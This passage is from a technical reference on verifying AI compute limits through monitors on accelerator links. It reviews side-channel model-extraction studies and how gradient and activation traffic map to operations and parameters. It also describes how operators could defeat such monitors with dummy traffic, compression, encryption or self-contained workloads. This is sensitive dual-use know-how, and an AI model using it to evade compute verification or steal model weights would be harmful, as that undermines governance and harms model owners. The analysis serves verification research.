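The training column also applies only if every parameter is trained. A common fine-tuning method freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones, so only the added ones need 16 bytes each. A 70-billion-parameter model takes up 35 GB at 4 bits per parameter, and 100 million added parameters need another 1.6 GB. An H100 could therefore fine-tune a model about 14 times as large as the biggest one it could train in full, if the activations fit in the remaining memory.

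Several well-known open-weight models fit on one accelerator for inference. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, from August 2025, has about 117 billion parameters and takes up roughly 60 GB at 4 bits, which leaves room on an H100. The largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, needs 203 GB at 4 bits and fits on a GB300 or a Rubin. At 8 bits it would fit on an MI455X with 27 GB left over. DeepSeek-R1, from January 2025, has 671 billion parameters, or 336 GB at 4 bits, so it also fits on the MI455X. Although it is a mixture-of-experts model, all its weights have to be in the accelerator's memory for the job to run without using the links.

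### Traffic sets no upper limit on work

A verifier cannot use the total traffic on the links as an upper limit on computation when the workload fits in the package, because an accelerator that has received very little data can still do a lot of computation.

The host can fill an H100's memory in little more than a second, and the accelerator can then work on the contents for months. Even if the monitor records the whole transfer, the amount of data is the same whether the accelerator then works for a minute or a year.

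Data a kernel writes to HBM also stays there for the next kernel, as long as the memory has power and nothing overwrites it. Nvidia's documentation of graphs that relaunch themselves includes a program that keeps a counter in the accelerator's memory from one run to the next and uses it to stop after 100 relaunches. Intermediate results can persist in the same way, so the host doesn't need to collect them and send them back.

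The remaining traffic is the launches, which are small and don't have to grow with the amount of work. In the example of the counter, the programmer could replace 100 with 100 million without adding a byte to the program, because both numbers fit in the same four bytes.

For any amount of work, some program could do it after the same small amount of traffic, given enough time. A limit on the work therefore has to come from the running time. If *P* is the accelerator's peak rate and *T* is its running time, the work *W* satisfies *W* ≤ *P* × *T*, regardless of what crossed the links.

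A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds. At 10^15 FLOP/s, one accelerator can do at most 3.2 × 10^22 FLOPs in a year, or about 1.3 × 10^22 at 40% utilisation, which is more realistic for training. That is enough to train the 4-billion-parameter model on roughly 530 billion tokens. Reaching the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOPs would take about 800 accelerator-years at the same utilisation.

The figure of 800 is an estimate. A verifier who wanted a strict limit would have to assume full utilisation, which lowers it to about 320. Using 8-bit numbers doubles an H100's speed, which would halve that. Newer chips also lower the figure. At 40% of the MI455X's 16-bit peak of about 5 × 10^15 FLOP/s, 10^25 FLOPs would take about 160 accelerator-years.

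*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a form of verification that relies on this kind of limit. A data centre keeps a register of what its chips were doing, the verifier checks the entries, and the data centre then has to show that the remaining unverified chip-hours are too few for a violation. In a large cluster, even a small unverified share may be too much. With 16,000 H100s, 5% comes to 800 accelerator-years a year, or 10^25 FLOPs. To put that work into a single model, however, the accelerators would have to exchange results over links that a monitor can watch. Some training methods need to do this only rarely.

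### Harms that need less computation

How much this gap matters depends on the harm a rule is meant to prevent. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) argues that hardware rules should apply to developers of the most advanced models, who typically use more than 100,000 H100s, and not to start-ups and academic researchers. It mentions the threshold of 10^26 operations above which a US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report a model. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 H100s would reach this threshold in about a month, while one H100 would need some 8,000 years. For a rule of that kind, a single package that computes without using its links hardly matters.

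O'Gara and colleagues base their view partly on evaluations of the models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1, which suggested a limited ability to help with large-scale cyberattacks or biological weapons. They also expected these abilities to grow. The order set a much lower threshold, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. One H100 would take about eight years to reach it, but an MI455X would take only about 19 months at the same utilisation, if the model fitted in its memory. A single accelerator could therefore cross that threshold without the traffic on its links showing how much computation it had done.

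Fine-tuning requires far less computation. One pass over 10 million tokens with the 70-billion-parameter model would take at most about 4 × 10^18 FLOPs, or three hours on an H100. In that time, an operator could train a model to refuse fewer dangerous requests, or specialise it for a harmful task. Scher and Thiergart concentrate on pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, whose size they treat as a rough proxy for risk. But they accept that agreements may later have to cover inference and post-training, the training that follows pre-training.

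Running a finished model takes even less computation per result. The H100 in the decoding example, serving one user continuously, would generate about 1.4 billion tokens in a year. This would take 2 × 10^20 FLOPs, about 1/50,000 of the AI Act's threshold, and the output would total about 5 GB. If the harm comes from what the model writes, a limit on computation offers hardly any protection, and a verifier would need to know which weights are in memory.

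Large training runs also make small-scale use possible. Meta needed 16,000 H100s to train its largest Llama 3 model, but one newer accelerator can run it. A limit on training can stop developers from producing such a model, but once an operator has the weights, the number of accelerators used for training no longer matters. Scher and Thiergart consider it difficult to monitor all use of a deployed model because the verifier would have to know about every copy. One approach they find promising is to keep the weights inside a closely monitored data centre.

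## What link traffic reveals about a model's architecture

When a limit on computation offers little protection, a verifier needs to know what kind of model an accelerator is running. Part of the answer is the model's architecture, meaning the types and sizes of its layers and the connections between them. Computer-security researchers have measured how much of this a thief could learn from an accelerator's wires, since a competitor might want to copy a model that its owner keeps secret. Their experiments are direct evidence of what each connection carries. The owners in these experiments did nothing to hide their models, though, and an operator under regulation might. (Calculations in this section without a named source are this reference's own.)

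### What the host link carries

In *Hermes Attack*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2020) recovered complete models from PCIe traffic. They considered a company that sells its model inside a device, such as a surveillance system or a car's computer. The buyer can open the device and connect a protocol analyser, which records every packet, between the CPU and the accelerator. The analyser sits where a link monitor on the host link would, but it can only record.

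Copy commands and launch commands matter most in the recording. A copy command moves data into the accelerator's memory and normally gives the destination address and the size. A launch command contains the kernel's arguments and the address of its code, which crosses the link beforehand.

For a convolutional layer, which slides small filters across an image, the arguments include the size and number of the filters, how far they move at each step, and the addresses of the input, output and weights. If one kernel writes to an address and a later kernel reads from it, the later layer takes its input from the earlier one. A thief can therefore work out the connections between layers without observing the activations. The weights themselves cross the link as plain numbers.

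The host's software translates each layer into kernels before it sends anything, so the traffic doesn't include layer types such as convolution. Nvidia also doesn't document the format of the commands. Zhu and colleagues filled these gaps in advance by running known models and comparing the traffic with the output of Nvidia's profiling tool. The resulting database links each kernel to a layer type and each setting to a position among the kernel's arguments. The method works because most software uses the same kernels from Nvidia's libraries. Many of the positions differed between accelerators, so the database needs new entries for new hardware.

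Even with the database, the recording needed a lot of cleaning. Only 1% to 2% of the packets were useful, and replies to read requests arrived out of order. Many kernels read the weights from a different address than the one where the host had put them, because an earlier kernel had copied them to another part of the accelerator's memory. Those copies never crossed PCIe, and Zhu and colleagues could follow them only because the host had launched the copying kernels with both addresses among the arguments. If an accelerator launched such kernels itself, as newer software allows, the recording would not contain these addresses.

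The experiments used three Nvidia gaming cards (the GT 730, GTX 1080 Ti and RTX 2080 Ti) and three image classifiers. The largest classifier, VGG16, had 15 million parameters, and the smallest, ResNet-20, had about 274,000. A recording of a model classifying a single image was enough to reconstruct it, which took 5 to 17 minutes. Zhu and colleagues then tested each copy on 10,000 images. On every card the copies had the same accuracy as the originals: 93.59% for VGG16, 91.45% for ResNet-20, and 98.25% for a classifier of handwritten digits.

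The copies made from recordings of inference lacked the originals' dropout layers, which switch off random parts of a network during training and do nothing afterwards. They also lacked settings such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step. A recording of inference can therefore yield the finished model but reveals little about how its developer trained it.

A monitor that started recording after the model was loaded would miss both the weights and the kernels' code. Without that code, Zhu and colleagues would lose their main way of recognising layer types.

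The analyser's memory also limits how large a model it can capture in one run. It could store 4 GB of traffic in each direction, and a larger version of VGG16, at about 500 MB, produced slightly more traffic than that because PCIe and the accelerator add so much other data. The 16 GB language model from the first example would be far too large. Zhu and colleagues mention an analyser with 64 GB of memory and suggest recovering a large model in parts over several runs.

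### Results that need the memory bus

Hu, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices by Hearing Architectural Hints*, assumed a thief who cannot read any data. The thief observes only the addresses, sizes and times of transfers, on PCIe and on the bus between the accelerator and its memory. The group published a later version of this work in 2020 under the name DeepSniffer. The original paper separates what each bus provides:

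| Connection | What the thief records | What the thief can calculate |
|---|---|---|
| PCIe | Kernel events, and the size of each copy between host and accelerator | How long each kernel ran |
| Memory bus | The time, address and type (read or write) of each request | How much each kernel read and wrote, and which earlier kernels produced the data it read |

A typical network runs as 65 to 1,500 kernels, and one convolution may use more than ten, so an attacker first has to work out which kernels form a layer. Hu and colleagues treated this like speech recognition, where the surrounding words help identify a sound that is often ambiguous by itself. Neighbouring layers give similar help because designers put layers in familiar orders. For example, a convolution rarely comes directly before a fully connected layer, because both are linear operations. The group generated 8,500 random networks,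 used 80% of them to train a recogniser, and tested it on well-known image classifiers.

The error rate is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to correct the predicted sequence of layers, divided by the true sequence's length. It was 0.017 for VGG19, or roughly one mistake in 60 layers, and 0.132 for the large version of NASNet, or about one in eight. On the more complex networks, the full method had an error rate of 0.104, compared with 0.5 for a version that ignored the order of the layers.

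Hu and colleagues then found the connections between layers by looking for data that one layer wrote to memory and another read back. They estimated the layers' sizes from the volume of these reads and writes. For most types of layer, the estimated input and output sizes were up to 98% accurate. Several combinations of filter size and spacing could still fit the same volumes, so the method produces a group of similar architectures. In an attack on ResNet18, images designed to fool networks built from the recovered architecture also fooled the original 75.9% of the time, compared with 43% for images designed to fool other networks in the ResNet family.

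Most of this would fail on a current data-centre accelerator. Hu and colleagues used an Nvidia K40, whose memory chips are on the circuit board, where a probe can reach the wires. With HBM, those wires are inside the package. Of the six measurements the recogniser uses for each kernel, only the running time comes from PCIe. The other five require access to the memory bus, as does finding the connections and the sizes of the inner layers. PCIe alone would still reveal the number of kernels, their running times, and the sizes of the network's input and output.

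Being unable to see the memory bus matters much less if the monitor can read the commands on the host link. The command arguments that Zhu and colleagues recovered include many of the sizes and addresses that Hu and colleagues had to infer from memory traffic.

### Data that moves on demand

How a program manages memory can change how much data crosses the host link during a run. Normally the host copies the weights into the accelerator's memory in bulk before the computation starts. With unified memory, the CPU and the accelerator share one range of addresses, and the system moves a block of data, called a page, when a kernel first accesses it. The weights then cross PCIe layer by layer while the model runs.

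In *Demystifying Arch-hints for Model Extraction*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2022) identified layers by the page faults and data transfers they caused. If a kernel needs a page that is not in the accelerator's memory, a page fault interrupts it while the host responds. In their software, convolutions and fully connected layers caused both faults and transfers. Pooling layers, which shrink an image, caused faults but no transfers, and layers that only rescale or adjust earlier results caused neither. The amount of data transferred for a convolution was almost equal to the size of its weights.

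The group tested eight image networks on a Titan RTX. They recovered about half of a network's layer sequence from either the length of the faults alone or the amount of data transferred alone. Combining both with the duration of the transfers raised accuracy to at least 80% on the smaller, simpler networks such as AlexNet. The paper's headline figure of 95% also requires measurements of the accelerator's cache, which a link monitor would not have. A thief would get them from a spy program running on the same chip.

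Wang and colleagues and Hu and colleagues both used Nvidia's measuring tools to imitate a wire tap, so their accuracy figures assume that a real tap would record the same events. Hu and colleagues did test random errors in the memory volumes, and with 30% noise the error rate on their validation networks rose from about 0.08 to 0.16. Of the three groups, only Zhu and colleagues used a physical analyser.

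Unified memory matters to a verifier mainly because it shows how much link traffic depends on the operator's choice of software. The same model produces one bulk transfer under ordinary memory management and a separate transfer for each large layer under unified memory. If the model fits in the accelerator's memory, this extra detail appears only until the pages have arrived, because later queries need no further transfers. Unified memory also makes running times less informative, because a kernel's time includes waiting for data.

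### Traffic between accelerators

*Beyond the Bridge* (Zhang, Nazaraliyev and colleagues, 2024) showed that four molecular simulations left visibly different traces in the delays on an NVLink connection. *NVBleed* (Zhang, Marquez and colleagues, 2025), a fuller study, tested whether a computer could tell 18 applications apart. Eight were molecular simulations, and ten were neural networks in training, from a simple regression model to ResNet-50.

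The spy in this study is an ordinary program on another accelerator that shares the link. It repeatedly times its own transfers, which take longer when the program it is spying on is also using the link. In some tests it also reads performance counters, which record how many bytes each link has received. On the tested systems, these counters included other users' traffic. Since 2019, Nvidia has offered a driver update that can restrict access to the counters, but the timing method needs no special access.

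The group recorded each application 50 times, trained classifiers on 80% of the traces, and tested them on the rest. The table gives the best F1 score in each case. F1 accounts for both missed and false identifications, and a perfect classifier scores 100%. Guessing among 18 applications would be right about 5.6% of the time.

| Accelerators in the job | P100, timing only | P100, timing and counters | V100, timing only | V100, timing and counters |
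|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82.7% | 92.2% | 96.8% | 97.8% |
| 4 | 88.0% | 95.4% | 89.2% | 88.6% |
| 8 | 82.3% | 90.9% | 73.4% | 85.4% |

The highest score corresponds to about 4 mistakes in 180 test traces. Scores were generally lower with eight accelerators, where the spy still observed only a small part of the system. In a separate test, the group identified which of 50 animated characters a rendering program was drawing. Even when they read the counters only once a second, their F1 score was above 40%, while guessing would be right 2% of the time.

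These results show that the pattern of NVLink traffic differs between known applications, but not that anyone can reconstruct an unknown architecture from it. Each classifier can only choose from a list of 18 applications, so it would give one of those names to an application that wasn't on the list. The neural networks were also small by current standards, and the group always ran each one with the same data and batch size. Changing either could alter the trace as much as changing the model.

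A link monitor would have much better data than this spy because it would be on the connection itself and could count every byte in each direction without inferring the traffic from delays. If it could read the packets, it could also identify the memory addresses the accelerators were using and the values they exchanged. Zhang and colleagues worked out part of the packet format from the counters and found that one packet holds at most 256 bytes of data. They did not examine the contents of other users' packets.

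Transfer sizes alone could help a monitor estimate how many parameters a language model has. Suppose two accelerators each train a full copy of a model with 8 billion parameters and average their gradients after every batch. At two bytes per gradient, each accelerator sends about 16 GB per update. The monitor could estimate the parameter count from this total by assuming two bytes per gradient, but the estimate would be too low if the software compressed the gradients before sending them.

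If the accelerators instead share the work of every layer during inference, they exchange vectors of activations. Each vector in the example model contains 4,096 numbers and takes up 8,192 bytes. If the model has 32 layers and the accelerators combine their results twice per layer, as is common, the monitor would record 64 exchanges of the same size for each token. It could then estimate the number of layers and their width. But a model half as wide answering two users at once could also produce 8,192-byte exchanges, so the monitor would need information about the batch to determine the width.

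### An operator who chooses the software

A verifier would have some advantages over a thief. Zhu and colleagues had to work out an undocumented command format, while a government could require Nvidia to disclose it. The government could also require the operator to declare the model's architecture and provide the kernels in advance. The monitor would then check the traffic against the declaration, which is easier than reconstructing an unknown model. The database of known kernels would become a list of approved ones, and any other kernel would warrant questions. Honest operators change their kernels often, however, so the list would need frequent updates.

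The operator would have advantages that the victims in these studies lacked, or at least did not use. The method in *Hermes Attack* relies on each type of layer having its own recognisable kernels, an assumption that some current software for language models already violates for speed. AutoMegaKernel, for example, runs a whole model as one kernel. The kernel's code and the plan it follows would still have to enter the package at some point, but a list linking kernels to layer types would be of little use, so the verifier would have to analyse the program itself.

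An operator who wants to conceal a model could go further by adding dummy traffic or making transfers of a fixed size at a fixed rate. Wang and colleagues mention both as defences against thieves, and expect them to reduce available bandwidth and speed considerably. For a language model already in memory, the overhead could be small because the host link is nearly idle during decoding. It would be much larger on the links between accelerators in a large training run.

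Such defences do not always work. In *NeuroPlug*, Shrivastava and Sarangi (2024) examined several that protect an AI processor's memory traffic. Encryption hides the data on the memory bus, but a thief can still record addresses, volumes and times. Many of the defences add dummy reads and writes. A layer's real volume is the same in every run, so a thief can repeat the measurement until the random part averages out and then subtract it. Using this and related methods, Shrivastava and Sarangi defeated every defence they examined, with at most 60,000 runs.

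They then proposed their own defence, which also compresses the data. The volume on the bus then depends partly on how well the data compresses, so a thief can no longer recover the true volume by subtracting an average. They estimated that this multiplies the number of architectures a thief has to consider by about 10^70. The estimate is for their memory bus design and does not carry over to PCIe or NVLink. Even so, it suggests that architecture estimates based on traffic volumes alone are unreliable if the operator controls how the software arranges its data.

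A complete and readable record is much harder to defeat this way. The operator can change the order, size and form of the transfers, but the accelerator still needs its instructions, weights and inputs. A verifier that trusts the accelerator can therefore rerun the computation from the record and examine the architecture directly.

### Encrypted links and access to the keys

In 2020, Zhu and colleagues listed encryption as the first possible defence against their method but noted that ordinary graphics cards could not encrypt their traffic. Some accelerators, including the H100, now can. The table shows how encryption changes what a monitor on the host link can see.

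| What crosses the host link | A monitor with the keys obtains | A monitor without the keys obtains |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Every value | The approximate total size, if it can recognise the transfer |
| Kernel code | The program | At most its size |
| Kernel launches | The kernel, number of threads and arguments | Small transfers and their times |
| Inputs and outputs | The contents, such as token numbers | Their sizes and times |

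The right-hand column assumes that the monitor can separate the types of transfer, which may be difficult. Hu and colleagues state that their method works on encrypted data, but it still needs readable addresses on the memory bus and a way to tell from PCIe traffic when each kernel starts and stops. In their experiment the profiling tool supplied the kernel times, so the results don't show that a monitor could find them in encrypted traffic. If the encryption leaves the packet headers readable, the monitor can still see the addresses of the transfers.

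The sizes and times of transfers can still reveal something about a language model's architecture. Suppose a monitor on an H100's host link records 60 GB going in, followed by a small reply every 4 milliseconds. At 3 TB/s, the chip can read at most 12 GB from HBM in that time. A dense model would have to read all 60 GB for each token, so this model is probably a mixture of experts that uses no more than a fifth of its weights for each token. This inference holds only if the 60 GB is almost all weights and each reply comes from one pass through the model. An operator could make it wrong by sending unneeded data at the start.

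Encrypted NVLink traffic leaves similar clues. The estimates based on 16 GB of gradients or 64 equal exchanges per token would still be possible, because they use only sizes and times. Zhang and colleagues' fingerprinting did not use the contents of the traffic either, so encryption alone probably would not prevent it. However, none of these groups tested a large language model, and the NVLink experiments used hardware from 2016 and 2017, without the switches that connect accelerators in a current rack. The published scores are therefore a poor guide to how accurate a monitor would be in a modern data centre.

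A monitor with the keys could read everything that Zhu and colleagues read, and it would not have to guess the layout if the chip's designer cooperated. But it could also copy the model, so an operator has good reason to refuse a regulator or a rival state this access. The weights may be the operator's most valuable property. The flexHEG proposal tries to avoid exposing them by having the guarantee processor release only a signed result. The processor would then hold the keys to the operator's models as well as the verifier's evidence, so a break-in would harm both sides.

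The operator could also keep the keys and disclose them only for periods that the verifier selects afterwards. The monitor would have to store the encrypted traffic until then, or store a hash of it while the operator is required to keep the traffic itself. This is easier on the host link, which carries about 3.7 TB a day in the earlier decoding example (a megabyte of commands per token at 43 tokens a second). A busy NVLink connection on an H100 can carry that much in a few seconds. If the selected period included when the model was loaded, the operator would also have to reveal the weights, unless a trusted machine did the decryption and checking.

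## Estimating the number of operations from link traffic

Laws such as the EU AI Act set their thresholds in operations, but a link monitor counts bytes. In distributed training the two are related, because both depend on the size of the model. How well a verifier can convert bytes into operations depends mainly on how the operator divides the work among the accelerators. (Calculations in this section without a named source are this reference's own.)

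### Gradient traffic and the size of the model

In data-parallel training, every accelerator holds a full copy of the model and processes its own share of the text. Let *N* be the number of parameters and *B* the number of tokens each accelerator processes per step, between two weight updates. According to EleutherAI's *Transformer Math*, the forward pass takes 2*N* FLOPs per token, since each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass takes another 4*N* because the accelerator computes gradients for each layer's inputs as well as for its weights. Each accelerator therefore does about 6*NB* FLOPs per step. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* derives the same formula by adding up the matrix multiplications in every layer. The formula omits the operations that compare tokens with one another, which are relatively few for short texts.

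At the end of the step, the accelerators combine their gradients in an all-reduce. This is a collective, or joint communication step, in which each accelerator starts with its own list of numbers and finishes with the sum of all the lists. According to *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025), Nvidia's communication library, NCCL, normally does this in a ring:

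1. The *p* accelerators form a ring, and each divides its gradients into *p* equal chunks.
2. Each accelerator passes one chunk to its neighbour, which adds its own numbers and passes on the result. After *p* − 1 rounds, every accelerator has the finished sum of one chunk.
3. The finished chunks travel around the ring for another *p* − 1 rounds, until every accelerator has all of them.

Each accelerator sends 2(*p* − 1) chunks. At two bytes per gradient, a chunk is 2*N*/*p* bytes, so each accelerator sends 4*N*(*p* − 1)/*p* bytes in total. With two accelerators the total is 2*N*, which is why the model with 8 billion parameters in the earlier example sent 16 GB per update. In a large group the total is close to 4*N*.

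Processing more tokens per step (a larger *B*) increases the computation but not the traffic. If *N* is 4 billion, each accelerator in a large group sends about 16 GB per step, whatever the value of *B*. It does 3.9 × 10^14 FLOPs per step with 16,384 tokens and 2.5 × 10^16, or 64 times as many, with 1,048,576. It doesn't need to hold a million tokens' activations at once, because it can process the text in small batches, add up the gradients in HBM and exchange only the total. A monitor could therefore estimate *N* from this traffic, but not *B*.

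Dividing 6*NB* by 4*N* gives 1.5*B* FLOPs per byte sent, so the size of the model cancels out. *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* (2026), a paper on training very large models, describes a similar cancellation for mixture-of-experts models as an advantage. More tokens per expert add computation without adding weight traffic, so the accelerator has more time to finish its transfers while it computes. Honest operators therefore have a reason to choose large batches, which make it harder to estimate the number of operations from the traffic.

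### Narrowing the range with timing and text

The traffic also shows when each step ends. *Beyond Traffic Matrix* (2026), a paper on network design for AI data centres, profiled a training step of a 7-billion-parameter model and found that the traffic came in bursts. The traffic was highly predictable because the order of computation and communication is fixed in advance.

Jiang, Ren and colleagues (2025) used this regularity in *LLMPrism* on a commercial platform whose owner does not know what its customers run. Their data came from the network switches, which recorded the addresses, start time, size and duration of each flow. By grouping accelerators that exchanged data, they identified 19 training jobs on 2,880 accelerators from one minute of traffic. They then used transfer sizes to separate gradient exchanges from the activations that accelerators pass along when each holds some of the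 layers. Within a step, activation transfers between two accelerators were all the same size, while gradient exchanges had several sizes. On five jobs with 1,024 accelerators each, this method classified every communicating pair correctly.

Jiang and colleagues treated the end of each burst of gradients as the end of a training step. In a test on 1,024 accelerators, their reconstructed timeline differed from the training software's own record by no more than 0.3%. However, they counted the gaps between transfers as computation, and they measured only how long each gap lasted, not how much the accelerator calculated during it. Their customers also had no known reason to disguise their traffic.

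Even so, the length of a step limits how much work it can contain, because an accelerator cannot exceed its peak rate. Suppose the monitor records 16 GB of gradients from an H100 every 10 seconds. At 10^15 FLOP/s, the chip can do at most 10^16 FLOPs per step, so a model with 4 billion parameters can process at most about 417,000 tokens. That rules out the batch of 1,048,576 tokens, which would take at least 25 seconds. The batch of 16,384 is possible, because it would take only 0.4 seconds at that rate and the chip might have been idle for the rest of the step.

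The host link can help with the lower end of the range. At four bytes per token, 16,384 tokens take up 66 kB and 1,048,576 take up 4.2 MB. If the monitor records 655 kB of text per 10-second step, *B* is about 164,000 and the work is 3.9 × 10^15 FLOPs, or 39% of what the chip could do in that time. The estimate is plausible because this is an ordinary rate for training. If only 66 kB arrived per step, the estimate would be 4% of what the chip could do. The operator might have a slow network, but the chip might also be training on text it generated itself or running a second job.

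The operator can also make the token count misleading without changing the model. The host can load text long before the accelerator uses it, the accelerator can process the same text several times, and the host can send text that no kernel reads. The count is therefore most useful if the monitor can also read the commands, or if the operator has declared the batch size and the verifier only needs to check it.

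### Activation traffic under tensor parallelism

Under tensor parallelism, in which accelerators share the work of a single layer, the traffic grows with the amount of text, unlike gradient traffic.

This estimate assumes a standard dense transformer layer of width *h*, which represents each token as a list of *h* numbers. The feed-forward part expands this list to 4*h* numbers and then shrinks it back to *h*. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) puts the forward work for such a layer at 24*h*² FLOPs per token, of which 16*h*² come from the feed-forward part. Comparisons between tokens add another 4*sh* FLOPs per token, where *s* is the length of the text in tokens. This addition is small if the text is short. As Avesani and colleagues explain, each layer typically needs two all-reduces in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, each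 covering *h* values per token.

Now let *t* accelerators share the layer, with two bytes per value and a ring all-reduce:

- Each accelerator does 24*h*²/*t* FLOPs per token in the forward pass.
- It sends 4*h*(*t* − 1)/*t* bytes per token for one all-reduce, and 8*h*(*t* − 1)/*t* for both.
- Dividing the work by the traffic gives 3*h*/(*t* − 1) FLOPs per byte, whatever the number of tokens.

With eight accelerators and a width of 4,096, the ratio is about 1,755 FLOPs per byte. If the model has 32 layers and processes a 1,000-token prompt, each accelerator sends 917 MB and does 1.6 × 10^12 FLOPs. Doubling the prompt length doubles both figures. In training, the backward pass does twice as much work as the forward pass but needs the same number of all-reduces, so the ratio for a whole step is 4.5*h*/(*t* − 1), or about 2,633.

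The monitor now needs the width *h* instead of the batch size. Traffic volume gives the product of *h* and the number of tokens, and the work is proportional to that product times *h*. If the estimate used a width of 4,096 when the true width was 2,048, it would be twice the actual work.

The monitor could estimate the width from other traffic. The example model makes 64 exchanges per forward pass, which suggests 32 layers, and the accelerators together loaded 8 billion weights at the start. A standard layer of width *h* has 12*h*² weights, so 32 of them would contain 8 billion weights at a width of about 4,560. This is 11% higher than the actual width of 4,096, because some of the model's weights are outside the standard layers.

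Long texts cause a larger error. The term 4*sh* increases the work by a fraction *s*/(6*h*) but does not change the traffic per token. At a width of 4,096, a text of 1,000 tokens adds 4% to the work, one of 8,192 tokens adds a third, and one of 131,072 tokens makes the total more than six times as large. Software that skips comparisons with later tokens roughly halves these additions. The formula 6*NB* also ignores text length. An estimate that assumes short texts could therefore be far too low for a model that reads whole books or large programs.

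Large training runs often combine tensor and data parallelism, which helps the verifier. The verifier can estimate the number of tokens from the activation traffic and the number of parameters from the gradient traffic. These are the two quantities in 6*NB*, so the monitor may not need access to the text.

### How ordinary engineering choices distort the estimate

The formula for gradient traffic depends on details that operators choose to gain speed or save memory. The table shows how these choices would affect the estimates of a monitor that assumed 4*N* bytes of traffic and 6*NB* FLOPs of work. In every row, the actual model has 4 billion parameters and the monitor has the correct token count.

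| Operator's choice | Traffic per step | *N* that the monitor infers | Estimated work divided by true work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit gradients in a ring, as assumed | 16 GB | 4 billion | 1 |
| 32-bit gradients | 32 GB | 8 billion | 2 |
| 8-bit gradients | 8 GB | 2 billion | 0.5 |
| Switches add up the gradients | 8 GB | 2 billion | 0.5 |
| Accelerators each store only part of the weights | 24 GB | 6 billion | 1.5 |
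| Accelerators recompute their activations | 16 GB | 4 billion | 0.75 |
| Each token uses 1/18 of the parameters | 16 GB | 4 billion | 18 |
| Accelerators send one gradient in 100 | 0.16 GB | 40 million | 0.01 |

Network switches can do part of the all-reduce. Each accelerator then sends its gradients to the switches once and receives the finished sum, which can reduce the bandwidth that the accelerators need by about half (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024, *Data movement limits to frontier model training*).

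NCCL can also replace the ring with a tree, depending on the hardware and the size of the transfer. *Snoopie* (2026), which presents a tool for displaying traffic between accelerators, tested both on eight accelerators in one machine. The tree in that test was a chain, and the accelerators at its two ends exchanged half as much data as the others. Records from all eight could reveal the pattern, but an estimate based on only one end of the chain might put the model at half its actual size.

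If a model is too large for each accelerator to store a full copy, operators often divide the weights among the accelerators, which collect them again when needed. *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* calculates that this raises the traffic by half, because the accelerators collect the weights once for each pass and then combine the gradients. If the operator divides a step into several batches, the accelerators repeat these transfers for each batch. The traffic then shows the number of batches, but still not the number of tokens in each.

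Recomputation saves memory by discarding most activations after the forward pass and calculating them again for the backward pass. The Megatron-LM paper counts this as one additional forward pass, which raises the work from 6*N* to 8*N* FLOPs per token without changing the gradient traffic. Under tensor parallelism, recomputation also adds traffic. *Demystifying the Communication Characteristics for Distributed Transformer Models* (2024) counts six all-reduces per layer instead of four. Traffic rises by half but work by only a third, so the training ratio calculated above would overestimate the work by about 12%.

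Mixture-of-experts models cause the largest overestimate in the table. The figure of 1/18 comes from DeepSeek V3, which, according to Petrie and Aarne, uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. The accelerators still exchange gradients for every expert that received tokens during the step, which in a large batch is normally all of them. The traffic therefore reflects the total number of parameters, although the number of operations depends on how many are used for each token.

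Compression causes the largest underestimate. An accelerator that sends only its largest gradients must also send their positions, so the true reduction in traffic would be smaller than the table shows. Other methods let groups of accelerators train separately for many steps before they exchange anything, which has the same effect on the estimate as a very large batch. O'Gara and colleagues warn that improvements in decentralised training, which needs less bandwidth between groups, may make it hard to detect how many accelerators are working together.

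Some of these errors partly cancel and others multiply. An estimate that accounted for neither 8-bit gradients nor addition in the switches would be a quarter of the true number of operations. A verifier could avoid many of these errors if the operator's declaration covered the number format and the communication method as well as the model. Even if the traffic matched the declaration, the accelerators could run self-contained workloads between the exchanges.

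### The flexHEG operation log

Petrie and Aarne propose using the links for attribution, tracing which accelerators' work contributed to an output. Their method assumes that each interlock already has an up-to-date count of the FLOPs on its own accelerator. They suggest this count could come from performance counters, analysis of the kernels' code or power use.

A correct operation count for each chip would not be enough to enforce a limit on training one model. Petrie and Aarne give the example of a developer who claims to use 80% of a data centre for inference and 20% for training, but is using all of it for one training run. A developer could also present successive stages of a single run as unrelated projects. To detect either deception, the verifier has to know which operations belong to the same run.

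Their log works as follows:

1. The operator switches every accelerator off for long enough to erase its memory, then on again. No results from earlier work remain in the package.
2. Each interlock generates a new session identity for its accelerator and sets that session's count to zero. The count then rises as the accelerator works.
3. When an accelerator sends data to another, its interlock puts a prefix on the message. The prefix contains the interlock's whole log, which lists every source it knows of and the highest count it has for each.
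4. The receiving interlock reads the prefix and adds any new sources to its own log. For a source that is already there, it keeps the higher of the two counts.

The number of operations that could have contributed to an output is the sum of all the counts in the log. For each source, the interlock uses the highest count reported, because it may receive reports of the same work many times. In Petrie and Aarne's example, one accelerator does 2,000 FLOPs and sends the result to a second, which does 1,000 more and sends its result back. With only a running total, the second accelerator would report 3,000, and the first would add its own 2,000 again and get 5,000. With a separate entry for each source, the first accelerator leaves its own entry at 2,000 and adds the second's 1,000, which gives the correct total of 3,000.

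A long message creates a loophole, because the accelerator may do more work after the interlock has sent the prefix and use the results in the rest of the message. The interlock therefore adds an allowance to the local count in the prefix and stops the message if the accelerator exceeds the allowance. It also holds back incoming data until the message is complete. An H100 needs about 36 milliseconds to send 16 GB over NVLink and could do 3.6 × 10^13 FLOPs in that time, so the allowance would have to be about that large. These allowances do not build up over thousands of steps, because the receiver keeps only the highest count for each source.

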